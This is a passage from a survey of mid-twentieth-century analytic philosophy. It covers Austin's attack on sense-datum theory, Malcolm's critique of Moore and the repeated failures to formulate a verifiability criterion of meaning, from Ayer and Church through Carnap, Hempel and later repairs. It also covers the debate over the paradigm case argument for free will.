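Ayer was Austin's main target in the lectures that became *Sense and Sensibilia* (1962). In *The Foundations of Empirical Knowledge* (1940), Ayer had discussed the theory that people never directly perceive objects such as pens and cigarettes. What they directly perceive are sense-data, which are something like the appearances of those objects. The traditional support for this theory is the argument from illusion. Lawlor (2017), in *Austin on Perception, Knowledge and Meaning*, divides it into two stages, the first about abnormal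 cases and the second about all cases. In outline it runs as follows:

1. A straight stick looks bent when it is partly under water.
2. The viewer is seeing something, but no bent stick is there, so what he directly sees is a sense-datum.
3. Misleading experiences like this one do not differ in quality from ordinary ones.
4. If people directly saw a completely different kind of thing in ordinary cases, one would expect the experiences to differ.
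5. Therefore people directly see only sense-data, even in ordinary cases.

Austin began by criticising the sense-datum theorists' vocabulary. *A.N. Prior on Austin's Sense and Sensibilia* (van Hulst and Cresswell 2016) reconstructs from manuscripts a review in which the logician A. N. Prior summarised Austin's complaints. Ayer said that the ordinary man believes he perceives "material things", but he never defined the phrase, and ordinary people also say that they see rainbows and shadows. "Directly" gets its sense from a contrast with "indirectly", as when someone sees a procession in a mirror instead of turning round to look at it. In that sense it is absurd to say that nobody ever sees a pen directly, and the sense-datum theorists had not explained any other sense.

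Austin replied to the second step that the viewer sees the stick. It looks bent, for want of a better description, though not exactly like a bent stick out of water. A straight object does not have to look straight in all circumstances, so there is no need to find some other object that really is bent.

He thought the step seemed plausible because philosophers had mixed up illusions with delusions. In an illusion, something real and public looks different from the way it is. In a delusion, nothing is there at all, as when an alcoholic sees pink rats during delirium tremens. A philosopher who treats the two as the same thing is led by illusions to think that the person must be seeing something, and by delusions to think that it cannot be material, and so concludes that the person is seeing something immaterial.

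Longworth (2017), in *Settling a Question*, quotes another example, a stage act called the Headless Woman. The performer wears a black bag over her head and stands against dark scenery, so she appears to have no head. Spectators who are fooled do not realise what they are looking at, but they are still looking at her and not at some immaterial thing.

Austin doubted the third step, since dreaming or seeing a mirage is usually not very much like ordinary perception. But his main objection was to the fourth. A lemon and a piece of soap are very different kinds of thing, yet a piece of soap could look just like a lemon. Two experiences may therefore be exactly alike even though only one is of a material object.

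Ayer had already accepted this last point. He took the argument to support choosing a language in which "see" would apply only to things that exist and are exactly as they appear. Austin suspected that such a language really appealed to people because they hoped to make statements that would never need correcting. He argued that no type of sentence guarantees this. Someone who says only that he seems to see something pink may still have to take it back, while someone who says "That's a pig" with the animal in plain view may be in a position where nothing could show that he was wrong.

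Prior agreed that many philosophers had been careless and had departed from common usage more often than they noticed, but he wondered how much the departures mattered. Austin's objection about the lemon and the soap shows that a premise is false however it is worded, so it does not depend on usage. Austin's objection to "directly" is easier to answer, because a theorist can redefine the word. Some of the original puzzle remains after both objections. As Lawlor points out, a traveller can seem to see an oasis where there is none, and one can still ask what makes another traveller's experience a case of actually seeing an oasis.

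Austin thought the contrast between "sense-data" and "material things" was itself spurious, and he did not claim to have proved that people directly perceive material things. He hoped to pass on a technique for dissolving "some kinds of philosophical worry, not the whole of philosophy".

### Excuses and the first word

In "A Plea for Excuses", his 1956 presidential address to the Aristotelian Society, Austin explained why he paid so much attention to everyday words. Over many generations, people have kept the distinctions in these words that proved worth drawing. Austin expected such distinctions to be sounder and more subtle, at least in practical matters, than any a philosopher might think up in an armchair in an afternoon. He added that asking what we should say in a given situation also means looking more carefully at the situation itself.

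Austin's most famous example concerns two donkeys in a field, one yours and one mine. I decide to shoot mine, take aim and fire, then discover that I have killed yours. In a second version, I aim at the right donkey, but the animals move as I fire and I hit yours. Many people use "by mistake" and "by accident" interchangeably, but after hearing both stories, most will agree that I shot your donkey by mistake in the first and by accident in the second. Without being taught a definition, they discover that they already knew how to distinguish being wrong about which donkey it is from having an action go astray.

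Austin hoped to "dispose of the problem of Freedom" by collecting distinctions of this kind. He held that calling an action free only rules out one of the many ways it might not have been free, such as being done under duress. It does not attribute a characteristic to the action, as philosophers had assumed. He therefore thought the proper subject to study was the various ways actions go wrong. Different excuses pick out failures at different stages, such as taking in information, judging the situation, planning and carrying out the plan. Studying them gives a more detailed account of action than the traditional question did, but it leaves open whether we should also count as unfree if the laws of nature settle everything we do, a possibility nobody noticed when the words were developing.

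Austin had allowed for discoveries of that general sort. Everyday speech developed mainly for practical purposes and without "the resources of the microscope and its successors". It also contains superstition and error. He therefore accepted that ordinary language is not the last word, and that people can in principle improve on it everywhere. He asked philosophers only to remember that it is the first word. He chose to study excuses because everyday language has a rich vocabulary for them and philosophers had not yet overworked the subject. He thought ordinary language would be a poor guide to time, because people can ignore puzzles in daily life that physicists have to face.

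Speakers also disagree about usage, but Austin found that most such disagreements disappear when people describe the imagined situation in more detail. He wanted philosophers to investigate any that remained, because two speakers who really classify things differently may have different but workable ways of thinking. He compared such a disagreement to finding an electron that rotates the wrong way, which would be a reason to do more physics.

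### Malcolm on what Moore knew

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore opposed idealists and sceptics by pointing to things everybody knows. Moore (1925), in *A Defence of Common Sense*, listed truisms such as that he had a living human body. In a 1939 lecture he held up his hands, said "Here is one hand, and here is another," and concluded that there are external objects.

Malcolm, who had studied with both Moore and Wittgenstein at Cambridge, helped to develop the paradigm case argument, according to which a word that people learn from standard examples must truly apply to those examples. He at first interpreted Moore as a defender of ordinary language, which Moore denied, but in "Defending Common Sense" (1949) Malcolm argued that Moore had departed from ordinary language. According to Vanrie's *What we all know*, Malcolm found three conditions in the ordinary use of "know": there is a question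 at issue and a doubt to remove, the speaker can give reasons, and some investigation would settle the matter.

Suppose a patient wakes after an accident with a heavily bandaged arm. When a visitor fears that the surgeon has amputated the hand, the patient answers, "I know I still have it; I can move my fingers." Here there is a doubt to remove, the patient has a reason for her claim, and a nurse could settle the matter by unwrapping the bandage. None of these conditions held when Moore stood in front of an audience with his hands in full view. Malcolm concluded that Moore was misusing "know" and that his assertion was therefore nonsensical. By the same reasoning, a sceptic who tells Moore that he does not know he has hands is also misusing the word, so neither side can win the argument.

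Vanrie thinks this mostly misses Moore's point. Moore held that we all know such things, not that he had some special knowledge of his own. Even the idealists know them, since they take it for granted that other people exist when they talk about other philosophers. "We all know that the earth is very old" has different uses from "I know that the earth is very old", and Malcolm's three conditions fit the "we" sentence less well.

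Wittgenstein discussed these matters with Malcolm during a visit to Cornell University in 1949, and their conversations led to his last work, *On Certainty*. Lemos, in *Two Criticisms of the Commonsense Tradition*, quotes Wittgenstein's remark in it that Moore does not know what he claims to know, but that it "stands fast" for him, as it does for Wittgenstein. On this view, people must treat some things as settled before they can doubt or investigate anything else. This is a reason for withholding the word "know" that does not depend only on when people would normally say it. Malcolm's version has to rule out the possibility that "I know that this is a hand" sounds strange because it is too obvious to be worth saying. Grice later argued that such a statement can still be true.

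### A charge without a general test

Malcolm's objection to Moore was very different from a verificationist one. "This is a hand" easily passes Ayer's test, since anyone can check it by looking. Malcolm's complaint was that Moore's situation lacked the circumstances in which people ordinarily say "I know". Malcolm did sometimes appeal to verification, notably in his later writing on dreams, but his objection to Moore did not depend on a rule about which sentences have factual meaning.

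According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, ordinary-language philosophers had no reason to exclude a new use of a word if the speaker supplied criteria for it. They objected when a philosopher introduced a new use without noticing and then presented it as a more accurate version of the old one. Carnap had made a similar complaint about the word "principle", but he required that the new criteria lead back to observation.

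Without a general test of meaningfulness, the ordinary-language approach was more flexible but slower. It had no formula that an opponent could refute by finding one meaningful sentence it wrongly excluded, but its supporters could not dismiss metaphysics all at once. For each problem, they had to show how the words were ordinarily used, where the philosopher had departed from that use, and why the problem depended on the departure. The last step is the hardest, because someone can misuse a word while asking a question that could be asked without the misuse.

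Ordinary-language philosophers disagreed about what should follow the dissolution of a philosophical problem. Wittgenstein wanted an end to the problems he treated. In the same spirit, Malcolm taught his students methods instead of theories, though he also defended a new version of an old proof that God exists. Ryle wanted to replace the dispute between materialists and idealists with an account of the logic of mental words. Strawson hoped for new knowledge and, as Hacker notes in *The Linguistic Turn in Analytic Philosophy*, rejected the label "ordinary-language philosopher".

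Austin wanted to dispose of some problems and make a better start on others. He compared philosophy to a sun that occasionally throws off part of itself, which cools and becomes a planet, as mathematics and physics had done. He thought the study of language might be the next part to separate and become a science, and that philosophers would then have rid themselves of "one more part of philosophy".

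## Whether verifiability can separate sense from nonsense

The verificationists had promised a general test of factual meaning, which anyone could check against examples. The test had to admit every factual claim of science and everyday life and exclude sentences such as Bradley's remark about the Absolute. From the 1930s to the 1970s, philosophers proposed one version after another, and critics found that each excluded or admitted too much.

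All these versions set analytic sentences aside and start from observation statements, such as "This is white". Philosophers disagreed about whether these statements describe physical objects or private sensations, but the main counterexamples work on either view.

### Proof and refutation by observation

The strictest version requires that observation could prove a sentence true. *Ayer on the criterion of verifiability* (2004), a set of lecture notes, defines a sentence as conclusively verifiable if some finite set of observation statements entails it, so that the sentence must be true if those statements are. A sentence is conclusively falsifiable if such a set entails its negation.

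| Sentence | Could finitely many observations prove it? | Could they refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| All swans are white | No | Yes |
| Some swan is red | Yes | No |
| Every liquid has a boiling point | No | No |
| Most ravens are black | No | No |

Some positivists had required meaningful statements to be conclusively verifiable, and called laws of nature an important kind of nonsense. Ayer thought the word "important" was merely a hedge. He added that the requirement would also exclude statements about the distant past, since historical evidence can make them highly probable at most.

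Requiring conclusive falsifiability counts laws as meaningful, because one black swan refutes "All swans are white". But it excludes "Some swan is red", because seeing any number of white swans can't rule out a red one somewhere. Both this requirement and conclusive verifiability treat a sentence differently from its negation. "Some swan is not white" is the negation of "All swans are white", yet observation can prove only the first and refute only the second. Pruss (2021) points out that we would expect the negation of a meaningful statement to be meaningful too. Ayer was committed to this, since he held that every meaningful statement is true or false, and the negation of a false statement is true.

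A verificationist might accept as meaningful any sentence that observation could either prove or refute. This rule admits both sentences about swans but still excludes "Every liquid has a boiling point", which has the form ∀*x*(Liquid(*x*) → ∃*y* BoilsAt(*x*, *y*)). Nobody could prove it without examining every liquid, or refute it without finding a liquid that does not boil at any temperature, and no finite series of experiments covers every temperature. "Most ravens are black" fails because nobody can observe that there are no more ravens to count. Claims about electrons fail too, because physicists introduced electrons to explain what they observed, and no set of observations entails that electrons exist.

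Carl Hempel, a German philosopher formerly of the positivists' Berlin group, reviewed the series of attempts in *Problems and Changes in the Empiricist Criterion of Meaning* (1950). He objected that nonsense can qualify as meaningful when it is part of a longer sentence. Any observation that proves "This is red" also proves "This is red or the Absolute is lazy", and any that refutes it also refutes "This is red and the Absolute is lazy".

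Hempel partly withdrew this objection in remarks he added when Ayer reprinted the essay in 1959. The rule that "A" entails "A or B" applies only if B is true or false, and on the positivists' view nonsense is neither. He thought the objection still worked against anyone who uses falsifiability to separate science from metaphysics but accepts that metaphysical sentences are true or false. Karl Popper, the best-known advocate of falsifiability, offered it as a mark of science, not a test of meaning.

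### Ayer's two formulas

Under Ayer's more liberal 1936 formula, a statement is factual if, together with some further premises, it entails an observation statement that those premises alone do not entail. "Every liquid has a boiling point" now passes because, together with "This is a liquid", it entails "This has a boiling point", which does not follow from that premise alone.

In "Verification" (1938–39), Isaiah Berlin showed that the formula counts any statement as factual because it puts no restriction on P. For any S, P can be the statement "if S then O". S and P together entail O, and P alone normally does not, so S is factual. Ayer conceded the point in the second edition of his book, in 1946, with his own example. "The Absolute is lazy" and "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white" together entail "This is white", but neither entails it alone, so both sentences satisfied his criterion.

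The proof has a small gap, because in some cases "if S then O" might entail O on its own. The American philosopher David Lewis closed the gap in 1988 with an argument that Blumson (2020) sets out in *Relevance and Verification*. Suppose that "if S then O" entails O for every observation statement O. In classical logic, not-S entails "if S then O", so not-S entails every observation statement. But some observation statements contradict each other, such as "It is light" and "It is dark", so not-S is a contradiction and S is analytic. Every sentence is thus either factual or analytic, and the formula classifies nothing as nonsense.

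Ayer had used the formula to dismiss theology, arguing that "God exists" cannot be an empirical hypothesis because adding it to other empirical hypotheses yields no new observation statements. But the formula counts "If God exists, this is white" as factual, and from that sentence and "God exists" it follows that "This is white".

Ayer considered forbidding additional premises altogether, but this would have excluded conditional statements from the class of factual ones. He decided to restrict the premises instead. His 1946 version has two parts:

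- A statement is *directly verifiable* if it is an observation statement, or if in conjunction with one or more observation statements it entails an observation statement that they do not entail alone.
- A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if in conjunction with certain other premises it entails one or more directly verifiable statements that those premises do not entail alone, and if each of those premises is analytic, or directly verifiable, or independently known to be indirectly verifiable.

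Ayer held that a non-analytic statement is literally meaningful if and only if it is directly or indirectly verifiable. To accommodate physics, he allowed analytic premises to be used in verifying a statement. A theory may then use terms that do not stand for anything observable, as long as a "dictionary" of analytic statements turns its claims into verifiable ones. He thought that metaphysicians never supply such a dictionary.

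Berlin's argument doesn't work against this version. "If the Absolute is lazy, this is white" is not directly verifiable, and it could count as indirectly verifiable only with the help of another statement about the Absolute that had already been shown to be verifiable.

The American logician Alonzo Church (1949), in his two-page review *Alfred Jules Ayer, Language, Truth and Logic*, found a premise that does qualify. He needed three observation statements, none of which entails another. Suppose that O₁ is "It is raining", O₂ is "The kettle is hot" and O₃ is "The door is open". Let S be any statement at all, for instance "The Absolute is lazy". Now consider the compound statement

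D: (¬O₁ ∧ O₂) ∨ (O₃ ∧ ¬S)

In words, either it is not raining and the kettle is hot, or the door is open and the Absolute is not lazy. The argument has four steps:

1. Add O₁ to D. If it is raining, the left half of D is false, so the right half is true and the door is open. D and O₁ therefore entail O₃, which O₁ alone does not entail, so D is directly verifiable.
2. Add S to D instead. If the Absolute is lazy, the right half of D is false, so the left half is true and the kettle is hot. S and D therefore entail O₂.
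3. If D alone does not entail O₂, then S is indirectly verifiable, because the only additional premise is D, which is directly verifiable.
4. If D alone does entail O₂, then each half of D entails it. In that case ¬S and O₃ together entail O₂, which O₃ alone does not entail, so ¬S is directly verifiable.

For any statement, then, the repaired formula counts either the statement or its negation as meaningful, and Ayer was committed to treating the two alike. The fourth step is not needed for a typical metaphysical sentence. Nobody thinks that "the door is open" and "the Absolute is energetic" together entail anything about a kettle, so the third step applies, and the formula counts Ayer's own example of nonsense as meaningful.

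Hempel's objection about longer sentences is also stronger against the 1946 version. "This is red and the Absolute is lazy" entails "This is red", so it is directly verifiable and must be true or false. If the thing is red, then "the Absolute is lazy" is true if the whole sentence is true and false if the whole sentence is false, so the supposed nonsense is true or false after all. Pruss adds that the negation of such a sentence is not directly verifiable, so Ayer's definition also treats some statements differently from their negations.

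Refusing to put nonsense into logical formulas, much as Hempel later suggested, would not help Ayer, because we would have to know whether S is nonsense before using the test meant to determine this. Morris Lazerowitz had raised a similar difficulty in 1937. If the test applies to propositions, and only meaningful sentences express propositions, we must decide whether a sentence is meaningful before we can test it. Ayer responded by applying the test to "statements" and stipulating that every indicative sentence, meaningful or not, expresses a statement. This lets us apply the test without first deciding whether a sentence is meaningful, but it also lets us put "The Absolute is lazy" into Church's formula.

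### From sentences to theories

Carnap (1936) had already moved away from verification in "Testability and Meaning", arguing that we can never completely verify a synthetic sentence but can only confirm it more and more. He called a sentence confirmable if we know what would confirm it, and testable if we also know a procedure, such as an experiment, for confirming it. He advised philosophers to avoid the words "meaningful" and "meaningless", because they have too many vague associations, and to ask instead whether an expression is a sentence of a specified language.

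Hempel developed this idea in his survey, proposing that a sentence has cognitive meaning if we can translate it into an empiricist language. The vocabulary of such a language consists of logical words, words for observable characteristics, and words that we can introduce by means of these. The language can express "Every liquid has a boiling point", however many instances remain unobserved. It has no term for "the Absolute", so the term can't appear even as part of a longer sentence. But Hempel then had to explain how the technical terms of science enter the vocabulary.

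Even "temperature" is hard to define in terms of observations. Suppose we define "*x* has a temperature of 20 degrees" as "if a thermometer is in contact with *x*, it registers 20 degrees". In elementary logic, a conditional is true whenever its "if" part is false, so an object that no thermometer is touching would have a temperature of 20 degrees, and also of 50 degrees. Carnap avoided this with what he called a reduction sentence: if a thermometer is in contact with *x*, then *x* has a temperature of 20 degrees if and only if the thermometer registers 20 degrees. This leaves the temperature of objects not in contact with a thermometer undetermined, but scientists can extend the concept to more cases by adding reduction sentences for other instruments.

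Two reduction sentences that define the same term by different instruments jointly imply that the instruments will agree when someone uses both on one object. Whether they agree is a fact about the world, so the two sentences cannot both be definitions. In this case, then, the dictionary that links a scientific theory's terms to observations is not wholly analytic, although Ayer had assumed it could be.

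Hempel doubted that reduction sentences could introduce terms such as "electric field", because we can give observable conditions only for fairly simple fields. Scientists understand such terms through a whole theory, and they can translate some of its consequences into observable terms. He also pointed out that even a modest hypothesis does not entail predictions by itself. We can predict from "The agent of tuberculosis is rod-shaped" that someone will see rods in a sample under a microscope only if we add many other assumptions, including the theory of the microscope.

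W. V. Quine argued from facts of this kind in "Two Dogmas of Empiricism" (1951) that statements about the world can be tested against experience only in groups. If no rods appear, a researcher can give up the claim about tuberculosis, but she can also blame the sample or the lens, and in principle she could revise the laws of optics. It is therefore a mistake to assign each sentence its own set of confirming and disconfirming experiences.

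The other dogma was the distinction between analytic and synthetic sentences. Frege's test for analytic sentences relies on synonyms, and Quine asked what makes two expressions synonymous. Applying to the same things is not enough, since "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" apply to the same animals but differ in meaning. Requiring that they *necessarily* apply to the same things would be circular, because the positivists had explained necessity in terms of analyticity. Quine concluded that nobody had drawn the boundary, and that people could in principle revise any statement, including the laws of logic, in response to experience.

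Grice and Strawson replied in 1956 that speakers largely agree about which new examples to call analytic, which would be puzzling if there were no distinction. They also thought it unreasonable to demand a definition of "analytic" that doesn't rely on related terms. These are good reasons to keep the distinction for clear cases such as "Pediatricians are doctors". But clear cases are not enough for Ayer's 1946 formula, which requires us to decide which premises of a disputed theory are only definitions.

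Quine continued to think that meaning depends on evidence, and as Uebel notes, he was later happy to speak of a "verification theory of meaning". Carnap already accepted that hypotheses are tested in groups, and had cited the French physicist Pierre Duhem for this view in 1934. This view undermines the practice of dismissing sentences one at a time, because a sentence that predicts nothing alone may belong to a theory that predicts a great deal. The critic then has to show that the theory would do as well without it.

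Carnap tried to meet this requirement in "The Methodological Character of Theoretical Concepts" (1956), which tests terms instead of sentences. He assumed a language with observation terms and theoretical terms, a theory T, and correspondence rules C that connect some theoretical terms with observation. A theoretical term M is significant if there is a sentence S_M, with M as its only non-logical term, that makes a difference to what the theory predicts:

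S_M ∧ S_K ∧ T ∧ C entails some observation sentence that S_K ∧ T ∧ C does not entail.

S_K may contain only theoretical terms that have already qualified, and the whole conjunction must be consistent. Terms therefore qualify one after another, beginning with those closest to observation. These rules keep the idea behind Ayer's 1936 formula but stop anyone from inventing a convenient premise, because the extra premises come from the theory itself.

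In 1975 the American philosopher David Kaplan published counterexamples showing that the criterion was both too generous and too strict. A simplified case shows why it is too generous. Suppose that, in some theory, all charged things and nothing else make an electroscope react. "Charged" then qualifies as significant, while Carnap's invented word "babig", which has no test, does not. Suppose we now define a thing as "chabig" if it is both charged and babig. "Something is chabig" entails that something makes an electroscope react, so "chabig" qualifies. Together, "Everything is babig" and "Nothing is chabig" entail that nothing is charged, and so that nothing makes an electroscope react, which "Nothing is chabig" does not entail alone. "Babig" therefore qualifies too, although we have added only a definition.

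The criterion is too strict when scientists can use two terms only together. Suppose a theory says only that charged things make an electroscope react, and we replace "charged" throughout with the new words "alpha and beta". A sentence about alpha alone predicts nothing unless "beta" already counts as significant, and a sentence about beta alone depends on "alpha" in the same way. The criterion therefore classes both words as insignificant, although the theory makes the same predictions with them as it did with "charged".

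By the late 1950s Hempel had given up looking for a sharp boundary. In remarks added to the reprint of his survey, he said that cognitive significance belongs to more or less comprehensive systems of sentences, and that the idea of a sharp distinction had "lost its promise and fertility". He recommended that philosophers compare systems by their simplicity, their power to explain and predict, and how well the evidence supports them, all of which are matters of degree. A critic can still say that a metaphysical system does worse than its rivals on every count, but the metaphysician can answer that comparison.

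### Objections to the principle itself

Another group of objections would apply even if the verifiability criterion were flawlessly formulated. Margaret MacDonald, a British philosopher who had heard Schlick lecture in London, asked how she could know which experiences would verify a sentence unless she already understood it. If she must understand it first, its meaning cannot be its method of verification. Schlick agreed that understanding comes before testing, but replied that a person can know what would verify a sentence without carrying out the test. Uebel finds this answer adequate. The objection succeeds against the idea that people discover what a sentence means by trying out tests, but Schlick did not hold it.

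A more famous objection applies the principle to itself. By the positivists' own classification, the principle must be analytic, testable or meaningless. It does not look analytic, since people who believe in an unobservable God do not seem to contradict themselves when they call their belief meaningful. If it is a testable claim about how people use the word "meaningful", the same believers are evidence against it. The remaining possibility is that the principle is meaningless by its own standard.

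Schlick regarded the principle as a truism, but he did not explain where such a truism belongs in the classification. In 1934 Carnap imagined a critic telling the positivists that they were cutting off the branch they sat on. He replied that a philosophical thesis can be either an assertion about some language or a proposal to use a certain kind of language. An assertion has to be analytic or testable, but a proposal does not, because it is neither true nor false. From 1936 he explicitly presented his empiricism as a proposal that the language of science should admit synthetic sentences only if observation could confirm them.

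Hempel offered a similar defence. He described the criterion as an explication, which replaces a vague idea with a more precise one. An explication can be better or worse, but not true or false. It should agree reasonably well with what people already count as intelligible and help to give a consistent general account of scientific knowledge. Ayer likewise replied in 1946 that the principle is a definition, but not an entirely arbitrary one. He said that anyone may define "meaning" differently, but that a statement that fails his test cannot be understood in the way that scientific hypotheses and common-sense statements are.

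The American philosopher Hilary Putnam thought the appeal to explication disingenuous, because the principle could rule out metaphysics and theology only by departing from what people ordinarily mean by "meaning". He also accused Carnap of arguing in a circle. Carnap compared choosing a language to choosing an engine for an aeroplane, where we ask which engine works best, not which is true. Putnam objected that this comparison assumes there is no fact about which language describes reality correctly, and that Carnap could reject such facts only by relying on the verification principle.

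Uebel, following the philosopher Thomas Ricketts, replies that Carnap did not have to prove that there are no such facts. He could ask what his opponents meant by them and meanwhile recommend an empiricist language for its usefulness. This frees Carnap from self-refutation, but a person can decline a recommendation without making a mistake. If Bradley prefers a language in which he can discuss the Absolute, Carnap can say that the discussion is of no use to science, and Bradley may agree. Carnap can no longer claim, as he did in his essay on eliminating metaphysics, to have discovered that Bradley's sentences are pseudo-statements.

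### Ayer's verdict and the later repairs

Ayer admitted much of this in 1946. He doubted that any metaphysician would accept the claim he was making for his definition. He still defended verifiability as a principle of method, but said that eliminating metaphysics effectively would also require analysing particular metaphysical arguments in detail. By 1959 he objected that the Vienna Circle's convention prescribed a use of "meaningful" rather than simply describing how people used the word. He was also willing to grant that metaphysical questions can be interesting.

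In a 1978 television conversation, the broadcaster Bryan Magee asked Ayer about the defects of logical positivism. Ayer answered that the most important was that nearly all of it was false. He recalled that his attempts to formulate the verification principle had always classed too few or too many statements as meaningful. He did not regret the general approach, and he never accepted synthetic a priori knowledge.

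In 1986 the British philosopher Crispin Wright suggested revising the formula to exclude idle premises. In Berlin's argument, O still follows if we replace S throughout with any other sentence, so the content of S contributes nothing. Wright required that every non-logical part of the premises make a difference to whether the conclusion follows. He had to amend the proposal in 1989, in a paper subtitled "Another Puncture – Another Patch", and further criticisms appeared in 2000 and 2001.

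Blumson leaves the formula unchanged and replaces classical logic with relevant logic. In classical logic a contradiction entails everything, so S and not-S together entail any observation statement O, which is another way to show that every S is factual under Ayer's 1936 version. This inference is invalid in relevant logic, which requires a connection between premises and conclusion. The inference from "A or B" and "not A" to "B", which Church used in his first two steps, is also invalid. Blumson constructs a model with six possible worlds and two observation statements, in which "The Absolute is perfect" is neither analytic nor factual.

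The repair conflicts with Ayer's view that only analytic and factual statements are true. If "The Absolute is perfect" is nonsense and "Grass is green" is true, then "The Absolute is perfect or grass is green" is true but not factual. Blumson suggests that Ayer could change the formula or the logic again, or give up his positivism. The model also proves only that the 1936 formula need not admit every sentence. It simply assumes that the Absolute's perfection has no consequences for observation, which a verificationist would have to establish in an argument with Bradley.

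Two recent papers draw on Carnap's work. In 2014 James Justus defended an amended version of the 1956 criterion, building on Richard Creath, who had answered Kaplan by judging theoretical terms in groups. Sebastian Lutz (2017) derived a criterion for sentences from a technique of the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. Ramsey had replaced a theory's theoretical terms with variables, so that a theory of electrons becomes the claim that something is related to observable events in certain ways. The new sentence has the same observable consequences as the original theory. Carnap tried to separate a theory's claims about the world from the conventions of its vocabulary by treating as analytic the statement that if the new sentence is true, so is the original theory.

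Uebel considers the search for a criterion unfinished and the obituaries of verificationism premature. Blumson reports no consensus that any revision of Ayer's formula succeeds. Even if one of these criteria survives every counterexample, it will not prove that metaphysics is meaningless, which is what Carnap and Ayer wanted to do in the 1930s. Carnap designed his later criteria for constructed languages, in which somebody has already chosen the observation terms, the theory and the rules. Within such a language, a criterion could show that a term makes no difference to what the theory predicts, which is a good reason for a scientist to drop the term. To conclude that a metaphysician who uses the word in English is saying nothing, a critic would also have to show that a claim can be about the world only if it makes a difference to observation. The formal criteria assume this, and metaphysicians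 deny it.

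## Whether the way we talk can settle what is true

Ordinary-language philosophers drew conclusions about free will, perception and the mind from facts about usage, for instance that people call some actions free or would find a certain remark odd. An opponent could accept all of these facts and still reject the conclusions, so the critics of the 1950s and 1960s concentrated on whether the conclusions followed.

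### The paradigm case argument

The paradigm case argument is the most direct step from how we talk to what is true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paradigm Case Arguments*, Malcolm first presented it explicitly in 1942, against philosophers who deny that space and time exist. To make that denial, a philosopher has to understand expressions such as "above" and "after". Malcolm thought that people can learn these only from real examples, such as a lamp hanging above a table. Anyone who understands the denial has therefore already met counterexamples to it.

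In the mid-1950s the British philosopher Antony Flew extended the argument to free will. He observed that we can teach someone the expression "of his own free will" by pointing to a man who, under no social pressure, marries the woman he wants. Flew held that such cases give the expression its meaning, so we cannot be wrong to apply it to them. Since such cases certainly occur, people sometimes act of their own free will. On this view, a determinist, who thinks that earlier causes settle everything people do, would be wrong to conclude that nobody is free, however good his evidence about the causes.

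In *Farewell to the Paradigm-Case Argument*, Watkins (1957) replied that Flew's argument proves far too much. Flew apparently did not believe in miracles, yet "miracle" is a meaningful word, so by his reasoning there must have been miracles for people to learn it from. Watkins pointed out that people could have learned the word in other ways. Someone might define a miracle as an event that science cannot in principle explain, or describe an imaginary case, such as a man who revives after being dead for a month. Neither explanation implies that a miracle ever happened. Flew's argument works only for words that nobody could learn in these ways, and Watkins saw no reason to think "free will" was one of them.

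Watkins compared it with "spy". Nobody learns this word by looking at spies, because spies try not to be recognised. The obvious examples are people convicted of spying, but all of them could conceivably have been innocent. Watkins also borrowed an example from Ernest Gellner, who soon afterwards published a book attacking the whole movement. In this example, everyone calls a man Tommy although his legal name is Theodosius, and a solicitor looking for the heir to a legacy needs to know his legal name.

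Flew could insist that a bridegroom who marries the woman of his choice is free by definition, but Watkins thought this would make the claim worthless. Suppose that the psychiatrist of one such bridegroom, Smith, becomes convinced that Smith acted under an obsessional compulsion. If "free" means "like Smith in this situation", the psychiatrist contradicts himself when he denies that Smith was free, and a philosopher who calls Smith free tells us nothing about him. If Smith is only a plausible illustration of freedom, the psychiatrist may be right, and a metaphysician may ask whether any of our illustrations are genuine.

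Flew later divided the paradigm-case argument into two premises. One is the fact that some men marry the women they love without threats or pressure, and the other is that such marriages are paradigm cases of free action. This version does not prove that there have been miracles, because people can agree that turning water into wine would be a miracle without agreeing that anyone has done it. *The paradigm-case argument and 'possible doubt'* (1962) likewise defended the argument by limiting it to the claim that usage shows that a concept applies correctly to a paradigm, but not that the paradigm exists.

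The word "witch" is a problem even for the later version. Villagers could teach the word to their children by pointing to actual women, but they called these women witches because they believed the women harmed people by magic, and none of the women did. John Passmore, an Australian philosopher, similarly suggested that we call bridegrooms free because we assume that nothing caused their choices, and that if every choice has a cause, we are as mistaken as the villagers were.

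An ordinary-language philosopher has a good reply to Passmore. A villager would readily say that by "witch" she meant a woman who used magic, but few people would say that by "He married of his own free will" they meant that nothing caused him to marry. People also use "free" to distinguish a happy bridegroom from one whose bride's father is holding a shotgun, although love explains the first man's "I do" just as well as fear explains the second's. If "free" meant "uncaused", it would not mark this difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 2010 survey by Monroe and Malle, which found that ordinary speakers had ideas about free will similar to Flew's.

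But usage supports Flew less well in unusual cases. Alasdair MacIntyre imagined that the bridegroom had fallen in love because of a hypnotic suggestion, and denied that he would then be marrying of his own free will. MacIntyre saw no relevant difference between explaining love by hypnosis and explaining it by glands. One could equally argue that hypnosis leaves a man free because glands do, so the example does not refute Flew. But it does reopen the question of what makes some actions free and others not, which Flew wanted to settle.

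The American philosopher Arthur Danto accepted Flew's account of the everyday expression but thought it irrelevant to the traditional problem. In a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *The Paradigm-Case Argument*, he observed that people say "He did it of his own free will" mainly to deny that someone forced him, and that they would still need to say this if everybody became a determinist. Peter van Inwagen, who later helped to revive the debate, also distinguished the free will that interests philosophers from the one people mention in daily life. This distinction answers Flew, but philosophers who draw it must then explain what they mean by free will, since many others claim to be discussing it in the ordinary sense.

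Malcolm's slogan "ordinary language is correct language" allows that people can be wrong about the facts. The argument succeeds when the disputants agree on all the relevant facts. Suppose that Jones and Smith see an animal clearly and agree about all its features. If Jones admits that people call such an animal a fox but insists that it is really a wolf, there is nothing left for Jones to be right about. The same is true of a philosopher who says that we never see people, because clothes cover most of them and skin covers their insides. Everyone agrees about what is visible, and English speakers call this "seeing a person". Disputants about free will do not agree that they have all the relevant facts, so the argument cannot end their dispute.

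Flew and Malcolm never thought the paradigm case argument was enough by itself. They also wanted to find out what had tempted people to deny something so familiar. Still, its reputation sank so low that, as Oswald Hanfling observes, critics of ordinary-language philosophy would reject an argument just for being a paradigm case argument.

### Evidence about what we say

These disputes assume that philosophers know how people use words such as "free". Benson Mates, a logician at Berkeley, questioned this at a conference in December 1957. His opponent was a younger colleague, Stanley Cavell, whose enthusiasm for Austin had been irritating senior members of the department. Hansen's *Must We Measure What We Mean?* reconstructs the debate.

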